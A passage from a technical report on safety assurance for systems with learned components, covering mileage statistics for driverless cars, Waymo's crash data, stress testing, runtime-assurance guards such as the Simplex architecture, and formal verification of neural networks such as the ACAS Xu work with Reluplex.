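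If confidence starts at 10%, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles. Starting at 50% takes about 273 million, almost the same as under the 3/p rule. If confidence started at 95%, the car would need no test. The method substitutes initial confidence for test miles, so someone has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe, but there are few driverless cars to compare. Confidence in a simple backup system that stops the car is easier to justify, because engineers can verify the system by conventional methods.

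Once deaths have occurred, the method requires far more miles than Kalra and Paddock's. To claim a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, a developer would need about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under theirs.

All of these calculations assume that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Chambers argues that complex systems change constantly, and that every new line of code or altered network parameter invalidates a safety claim based on operating hours. Taken literally, his argument would make every operating record worthless, including those of airliners.

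Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer states how confident it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version drove 69 million miles without a death and the developer is certain that the new one is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. It needs more because the developer has replaced a strong belief about the car itself with a weaker one about how it compares with its predecessor.

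The same calculation applies to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the developer is 90% confident that the car will do no worse in the new setting. In that example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting are worth about 120 in the new one. Chambers is therefore wrong that old evidence has no value, although it loses most of its value in this example.

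### Making rare failures appear sooner

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so engineers try to devote more of their testing to dangerous moments. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. All three usually require a simulator and a model of how often different disturbances occur.

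Importance sampling is the standard method for estimating the probability of a rare failure. Testers make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then give each resulting failure less weight to correct for this.

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian when, and only when, the pedestrian steps out suddenly and the road is icy. Each condition occurs independently in one run out of 1,000, so a collision happens in one run out of a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 collisions. If testers raise both probabilities to one in ten, they get about 100 collisions in 10,000 runs. Each condition is now 100 times too common, so each collision is counted as 1/10,000 of a collision. The weighted total is about 0.01 collisions in 10,000 runs, which gives the correct rate of one in a million.

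The method works well only if the testers know what to make more common. Suppose the car also crashes whenever low sun blinds its camera, which happens in one run out of 100,000. The true probability of a crash is now about eleven in a million. But the testers did not make low sun more common, so there is about a nine in ten chance that none of their 10,000 runs will include it. In that case, they will report one in a million with a small margin of error. More runs would eventually correct the estimate, but the testers could not tell from the first result that they needed more.

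Lee and colleagues' adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work best. The program chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. Its reward is higher when the aircraft come closer to colliding and when the disturbances are more probable. If one route to a collision needs a single one-in-10,000 event and another needs five one-in-ten events in a row, the program should choose the first, because the second has a probability of only one in 100,000.

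The program tries many sequences of disturbances and spends more time on the promising ones, but it keeps trying others in case they turn out better. It controls the disturbances through the random number generator, so it does not need access to the simulator's internals. Engineers can therefore use it on a complicated simulator that contains the real software.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They looked for likely near-collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft. They also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was to replace, to find cases in which only the new system failed. This comparison is useful even when neither system is perfect, because it shows what protection passengers might lose in the change. The development team received the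 results. Other researchers have since applied the method to driverless cars using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances.

The most likely failure may not account for most of the risk. If the most likely route to a collision has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand other routes have a probability of one in 100 million each, a collision is ten times as likely to happen by one of the other routes. The search is also incomplete, which Lee and colleagues accept in order to test much larger systems.

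In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) combined a learned search with an estimate of the crash rate. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because crashes are so rare that almost every moment of training is uninformative. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones. The researchers then tested a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and weighted the results to recover the natural crash rate.

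They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles, the distance would fall to between 110,000 and 11 million miles, which a developer could manage before release. But the resulting rate would describe traffic in which people drive like the simulated drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) draws on this work to assess cars before large-scale deployment. Accelerated tests are the main answer to Strigini's point that the operating record comes too late, but like proofs, they rely on a model of the world.

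### Waymo's record

The best evidence for the statistical approach comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rounded counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

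| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. It gets its crash data from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the totals. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Because crash rates vary a lot within a city, Waymo then adjusts the human figures to give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

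An average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove understates how often human drivers are in crashes. Waymo avoids this error by counting the vehicles involved in crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers.

People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and raises the human injury rate to account for them. This correction is uncertain because the true share may differ between cities, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The other two comparisons use no such correction.

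The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Kalra and Paddock report that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, so sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Its benchmark is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

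Waymo's advantage over human drivers seems to depend little on the age of the drivers' cars. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of earlier data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. Because IIHS's injury result agrees with Waymo's, Waymo's is unlikely to come from a convenient choice of method.

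Some of Waymo's results also rest on very few crashes. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, which its page lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and a car no safer than a human driver would have had none about 15% of the time. The total for all five areas is much more reliable. Even if Waymo had been less lucky and had nine serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be about 85%.

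Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed under the 3/p rule for 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

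The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they would not reveal a kind that only software causes.

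The record also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of its cities gets much snow. The result also applies only to Waymo. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because none of them publishes its driverless mileage.

### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless-car safety, argues that a good average does not make a repeated, preventable failure acceptable. If a software fault made Waymo's cars hit cyclists towing trailers and caused 20 injury crashes, the company's total would rise from 183 to 203. The reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%, a change that is easy to miss in the headline figure. Yet a test with a bicycle trailer might have exposed the fault and prevented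 the harm, which would fall on people who may never ride in a driverless taxi.

Advocates of operating records can reply that analysts can look beyond the overall figure, since Waymo also breaks its crashes down by type. Its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65, a reduction of 86%. With another 20, the reduction would be only 55%, and analysts would presumably look for the cause. The actual figures already include a difference to investigate. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections is 96%, but it is only 48% for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, which make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Since Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, the figures alone do not show whether its cars brake unexpectedly or other drivers follow too closely.

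For companies that do not publish their mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. A type that makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes deserves attention, but this method can't show whether the company's vehicles crash more or less often overall than human drivers do.

Breaking the data down works less well for rarer faults. If the fault had caused two crashes with cyclists instead of twenty, the reduction would have been 83%, too close to 86% to stand out. Smaller categories do not solve this, because each contains fewer crashes and is more affected by chance. Somebody has to read the individual crash reports and recognise that the two crashes have the same cause.

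The better reply is that the injury count already includes the people hurt by hidden faults. A low count therefore means that all the faults together, known or not, have done little harm so far, which a list of proven properties can't show. If a regulator had kept Waymo's cars off the road until engineers had ruled out every hidden fault, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes, by Waymo's figures.

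This is a strong argument for letting the cars drive, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place or skipping an easy test that would reveal a new one. Companies, including Waymo, issue recalls for single faults even when their overall record is good.

The total also covers only past driving. Unlike human drivers, driverless cars in a fleet share software, so a bad update could give thousands of them the same fault on the same day. Chambers recalls a similar failure in 2019, when a single faulty rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. Waymo's figures combine all of its software versions, which increases statistical power but makes a recent decline in safety harder to see. Its cars drove about 50 million of the 271 million miles between April and June 2026. If their injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would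 have fallen by only about three percentage points.

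## The case for guarding learned components with simpler systems

A faulty software update to a car does less harm if a simpler system, which the update does not change, can still apply the brakes. Some engineers want such a guard around every learned component that could hurt someone. They argue that nobody understands a large learned component well enough to certify it, so people should rely on the simpler parts around it, which engineers can fully analyse.

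The National Academies support the first half of this argument. Engineers can't inspect a large neural network for gaps and errors, because it is hard to work out what the features inside it stand for. Error rates are also far too high, since 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but engineers expect some critical systems to fail less than once in a billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because a camera records a pedestrian many times and the detector can miss a few images and still detect the pedestrian. But if something about the pedestrian causes the detector to miss one image, it may well miss many in a row.

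Engineers can sometimes argue that conventional software may contain no faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone could make that argument about a learned model used in the real world, because its failures are too easy to find.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two approaches to assuring systems that contain learned components. The "dependability" perspective places as little trust as possible in the learned component and surrounds it with layers of less complex systems, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional methods. The "trustworthiness" perspective tries to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Proofs about a neural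 network and tests of it on a million images both belong to the trustworthiness perspective.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability approach, which engineers already use for bought-in software of uncertain origin. A year later, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urged developers and regulators to pursue the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". They consider the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. The two groups still partly agree, because Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors and a backup system, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need some learned parts.

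### Switching to the backup in time

Using a guard during operation is known as runtime assurance. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It works as follows:

1. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
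2. A monitor checks whether a verified backup could still keep the system safe if the action went ahead.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, a switch gives control to the backup.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup can brake at 5 m/s². The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it covers another 10 m first. The monitor must therefore act while at least 50 m remain. If it waits until 30 m remain, the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, even if the backup works as designed.

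The required distance depends heavily on the speed and the road:

| Speed | Distance needed at 5 m/s² (dry road) | Distance needed at 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 195 m |

At 20 m/s, a monitor set for a dry road will act 40 m too late on a slippery one. If it is always set for a slippery road, it will brake for obstacles that the learned controller had plenty of room to avoid. Engineers have to design the rule for switching to the backup separately for each system, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the rule's quality depends on how well they can describe the region from which the backup can recover.

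Aviation has had a standard for such designs since 2017. The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), was written with drones in mind but may also suit some piloted aircraft. The 2017 edition distinguished the limit that an aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts, with enough room between the two to allow for every delay. The 2021 edition makes clear that the guard covers only situations in which the monitor can detect the danger and the backup can deal with it.

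### Proofs about the guard

Analysing every possible input is more practical for a guard than for a neural network. In the braking example, the monitor needs only the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and one formula covers every combination of the two.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a more general result for a guard that can request a second action from the learned component. If the monitor rejects the first action, it reports which limit that action would break and requests another. The car carries out the first or second action only if the monitor has approved it, and otherwise the backup takes over. The backup's action is safe by design, so the car's action is safe in all three cases.

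The proof does not depend on what the learned component proposes, so it holds even if every proposal is wrong. Developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. They still have to show that the monitor never approves an unsafe action and that the backup always has a safe one available, and they must assume that the brakes work.

Guarding a learned component with a simpler system greatly reduces what engineers have to search. But it doesn't improve the learned component, and a car whose detector constantly failed would be stopped most of the time.

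### A monitor that needs to see

The hardest part of the braking example is knowing that an obstacle is 50 m away. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the "local model", which records what is around the system, from the "domain model", which describes how those things behave. The formula for stopping distance is part of the domain model and is easy to verify, but the obstacle's position is part of the local model and, on roads, usually comes from a learned component.

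A drone that must stay inside a certain block of airspace can be guarded without AI, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate it and turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "assuredly guarded". They call a system "unassuredly guarded" if the guard itself depends on AI, as it does in a car whose monitor uses the learned detector's list of objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor can work correctly and still miss the danger, because it only checks for collisions with objects on the list.

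Designers can give the monitor its own sensors and software so that it is less likely to fail when the main system does. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000, and their failures are independent, together they will miss one in 100 million. But some obstacles are hard for any system to recognise. If the monitor misses one in a hundred of the obstacles that the main system misses, together they will miss one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no feasible test could establish full independence, for the same reason that testing can't establish very low failure rates.

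Another solution is to give the monitor an easier task. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that only checks whether something is in the way doesn't need to classify it.

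Bansal and colleagues use a monitor of this kind. It relies on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and on a conventional program that groups the measured points into objects. Earlier work had shown that this program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the equipment. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m, for example, the monitor is certain to detect a 1.1 m tall obstacle from 50 m away, which is just enough distance for a car at 20 m/s to stop on a dry road. It is certain to detect a 0.7 m tall obstacle only from 30 m, so the car would have to slow to 15 m/s to be sure of stopping in time.

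The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. An oncoming car at 20 m/s would cover 90 m in the 4.5 seconds that the first car needs to stop, so 50 m would be far too little. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still useful on highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. The guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, which is one of the main dangers in a city.

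The guard was tested in a simulator, with ten runs for each design. Replaying the driving commands from an empty road imitated a detector that had missed a parked obstacle. The car hit the obstacle in every run without a guard and stopped in every run with one. But when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car with the basic guard completed only one run in ten because it kept braking.

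Bansal and colleagues then let the guard use the learned component's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it could respond more gently to obstacles in other lanes. The car completed seven of ten runs, still without a collision. They argue that this change keeps the original guarantee, because a car that misjudges its lane is already unsafe, as is a car with broken brakes.

That is true of a lane error on its own, but their analysis shows that the extended guard offers less protection than the basic one if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. They treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both rely on the same network and sensors, so low sun or snow could plausibly disrupt both at once.

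Engineers can also change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle could run on an isolated track instead of a shared road, which would remove the need for sophisticated perception. The shuttle would lose much of what makes driverless cars attractive, but it may suit an airport or a large factory.

### When stopping is not safe

Many guards for cars can only brake. On a freeway, a driver following at 30 m/s needs 105 m to stop on a dry road, so an unnecessary emergency stop can itself cause a crash. Stopped robotaxis have also got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, where a Cruise robotaxi further injured a pedestrian by pulling over while she was trapped underneath.

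Braking also does nothing about many other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, only some of which were forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions, but not at all when another car crossed the test car's path at an intersection. A US rule will nevertheless require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, with stricter requirements than the tested systems had to meet.

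Adding a layer between the learned driver and the emergency brake can make emergency stops rarer. Nuclear power stations have a similar layer, meant to keep the reactor within safe limits while it runs so that emergency shutdown is seldom necessary. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example for cars, the main system detects a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop hard. A middle layer, which may itself use learned perception, would change lanes well before that, with the emergency brake as a backup if it failed.

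An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre. Collisions with the ground are the leading cause of deaths in F-16 fighters, partly because high g-forces can make pilots lose consciousness. When an automatic system predicts such a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a less abrupt guard on a modified F-16 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The guard repeatedly checks that, if the backup manoeuvre began now, the aircraft would stay within its limits and finish in a condition that the backup can maintain, such as level flight. As the margin shrinks, the guard mixes more of the backup's commands into the pilot's. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

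By the 3/p rule, 14 successes show with 95% confidence only that the guard fails in less than about one such test in five, so most of the confidence in it has to come from the mathematics. The guard also supervised a human rather than a neural network, though it would treat a network's commands the same way. Conventional instruments can measure everything the guard needed, but they can't measure everything a guard for a car in traffic would need.

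Engineers have also applied runtime assurance to spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are still developing a joint standard that would require independent verification of learned components. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most guards for self-driving cars deal with immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. A command can pass all these checks and still send the car somewhere from which it can't complete its trip.

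Guards are attractive partly because the alternatives are still limited. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends them as a complement to other methods while complete verification of realistic learned systems is out of reach. In its design, testing helps set the monitor's thresholds and verification supplies the limits the monitor enforces, so developers who use a guard still need both methods.

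### A guard for a variant caller

In bioinformatics, the closest equivalent to a guard is a confirmatory laboratory test. When a variant caller reports a disease-causing variant, the laboratory can check that position by Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one short stretch of DNA at a time. If the results differ, the laboratory withholds the finding and investigates. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system arrives at a design or plan if there is a reliable independent check on it.

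A laboratory usually has far more time to check a result than a car or an aircraft does. A confirmatory test can take days, and withholding the result in the meantime is often safe, though not for a newborn in intensive care who needs a diagnosis quickly. The second test also has to be independent of the errors it is meant to catch. If somebody has swapped two patients' samples, both methods will agree on the wrong answer unless the second one uses a new sample from the patient.

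Confirmation works much better against false alarms than against missed variants. Suppose 100 patients have a disease-causing variant, and the caller finds it in 95 of them but also reports it in ten healthy people. Retesting all 105 positive results will clear the ten healthy people, but the five missed patients will never get a second test, because only positive results are retested. To find them, the laboratory would have to retest everyone at every position where a harmful variant might lie.

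A conventional program can find poorly read stretches of DNA by counting how often the machine read each position. Sequencing those stretches again can catch some of the missed variants. Like the lidar monitor, the program doesn't need to solve the problem that the learned component solves. But it can't detect a variant that the caller overlooked in a well-read stretch. A human expert might, although Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automated systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely.

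## Can a neural network be checked on every input?

Researchers have checked some neural networks on every input in a stated range, but these were small networks that take in a few measurements. For networks that process camera images, complete searches have mostly covered small changes to individual images. A rule about pedestrians would also need a definition of "pedestrian", which nobody has. Engineers often put a guard around a neural network because they doubt that anyone can check the network itself.

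### Splitting a network into linear pieces

Even a network with five inputs has too many cases to check one at a time. Testing 1,000 values of each input would take 10¹⁵ combinations and still leave the values in between untested. A complete search therefore has to check whole ranges of inputs at once.

Checking a neural network on every input is easiest if the network is made of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of the values it receives. If the sum is positive, the ReLU is "on" and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. In symbols, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), where x is the weighted sum.

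Take a network with one input, x, and two ReLUs, whose output is f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Suppose x can be anything between −2 and 2, and the rule is that f must never exceed 1.

The simplest way to cover every x is to work out the range of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so f must lie between −1 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to settle the question. f could reach 2 only if ReLU(x) were 2, which requires x = 2, while ReLU(x − 1) were 0, which requires x to be 1 or less.

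Splitting the range at 0 and 1, where the two ReLUs switch on, solves the problem:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

On each of the three pieces, f is a straight line that never goes above 1, so the rule holds for every x in the range.

Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, but only three occur here, because x can't be below 0 and above 1 at the same time. A good checker needs only two cases, split at x = 1. Below the split, f equals ReLU(x), which is at most 1. Above it, f is exactly 1. Reducing the number of cases matters because each additional ReLU doubles the number of possible patterns.

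### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X. It either reports "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can hold its course, or advises a weak or strong turn left or right. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total.

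Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

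*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that was used to check these networks. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so the system could still give wrong advice between the tested cases.

Reluplex looks for an input that breaks a given rule. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the sum that goes in and one for the value that comes out, and at first it doesn't require the output to be correct for the input. It uses the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, to bring all the variables within their limits. Then it repairs the ReLUs whose outputs are wrong for their inputs. A repair may push other variables outside their limits, and Reluplex then has to correct those too. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into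 two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off.

Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which often determines whether other ReLUs are on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. When the limits in a case contradict each other, Reluplex drops that case, and it can sometimes undo several splits at once, as a SAT solver does. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the rule.

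In the worst case, a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a network on every input is as hard as solving SAT problems, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all of those. Their proof shows how to turn any SAT problem into a network. In the colouring puzzle, for example, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be 1 if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are red and 0 if they are blue. The clause "at least one of 1, 2 and 3 is red" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up the results for all 32 clauses, and the puzzle has a solution only if that sum can reach 32.

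The ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, four of them on most or all of the networks and six on one network each:

| Rule | Networks checked | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
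| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–10. Rules for single networks | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 42 proofs of rule 3 took about eight hours in total, while the single proof of rule 6 took 50 hours. The number of nested splits always stayed well below 300, the number of ReLUs.

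Rule 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so if they have just advised a turn, they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. In this case, the search had found a fault in the rule. The counterexample to rule 8 was a real error, in which a network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

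The proofs of rule 3 also exclude only one obviously wrong piece of advice. They can't show that the network's advice prevents a collision, which is a closed-loop property. The rule covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. The aircraft would reach each other in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by only three degrees.

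### Counting the inputs that break a rule

A counterexample shows that a network breaks a rule on some input, but not how often it does so. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, developed ways to measure the share of inputs on which a network breaks a rule.

Their exact method checks whether any input in a range breaks the rule and whether any input obeys it. If both are true, it cuts the range in half and repeats the checks on each half. Suppose the rule for the two-ReLU network were that f must never exceed 0.5. Every input from −2 to 0 obeys the rule, and every input from 1 to 2 breaks it. The range from 0 to 1 contains both kinds, so the method halves it again and finds that the violations begin just above 0.5. They therefore make up 1.5 of the 4 units from −2 to 2, or 37.5%.

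With more inputs, the boundary between good and bad cases runs through many more boxes, which the method has to keep dividing. It took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, but had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs and the same number of ReLUs. It also ran out of time on ACAS Xu.

Marzari and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method. It repeatedly splits the inputs into two parts, each with about half of the violations, and keeps one part at random. When the remaining region is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales the result up. Repeating the whole process 350 times gives limits on the true share of inputs that are violations, with at least 99% confidence. For one ACAS Xu network, the method took four hours to show that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in question break rule 2.

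The developers had judged violations of this rule acceptable, so the figure isn't a rate of dangerous advice. The inputs are also unusual, with the intruder at least 17 km away and moving at no more than 60 feet per second while the aircraft itself flies at about the speed of sound. Marzari and colleagues counted all such inputs equally, regardless of how often real aircraft encounter them.

Finding this violation did not require a complete search. If at least 2.35% of inputs break the rule, 100 inputs drawn at random will include a violation about nine times in ten. Complete search is more useful for violations too rare to find this way, and for proving that there are none.

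### How far the tools reach in 2026

The tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 of them in July 2026. One part repeated the ten ACAS Xu rules, with rules 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. Three tools solved every case within the 116-second limit, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time.

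Most of the best tools still split ReLUs into on and off cases, but they first calculate tighter bounds. In the two-ReLU example, simple ranges gave an upper limit of 2. A tighter limit comes from replacing each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it from above or below. For x between −2 and 2, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 2)/2, and ReLU(x − 1) is never below (x − 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first gives an upper limit of 1.5, without any splitting. The tools adjust the slopes of such lines automatically and split only where the bounds are still too loose. They can handle many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

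The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, by proof or by counterexample. Almost all of the 209 that it left unsolved involved networks that process images. These are its results on a selection of the tasks:

| Network | Average time limit per case | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
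|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2 minutes | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 6 minutes | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | 5 minutes | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 2 minutes | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained for easier checking | 6 minutes | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

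A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to check. VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet-16 cases. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters but use operations more complicated than ReLUs, and the tool left more than a third of their cases unsolved.

The range of inputs a proof covers matters more than the number of parameters in the network. The ACAS Xu rules apply to broad ranges of distances, angles and speeds. A typical rule for an image classifier is that its answer for one photograph must stay the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. A proof of such a rule covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost the same. Some of the VGGNet-16 cases allowed only a single pixel to change.

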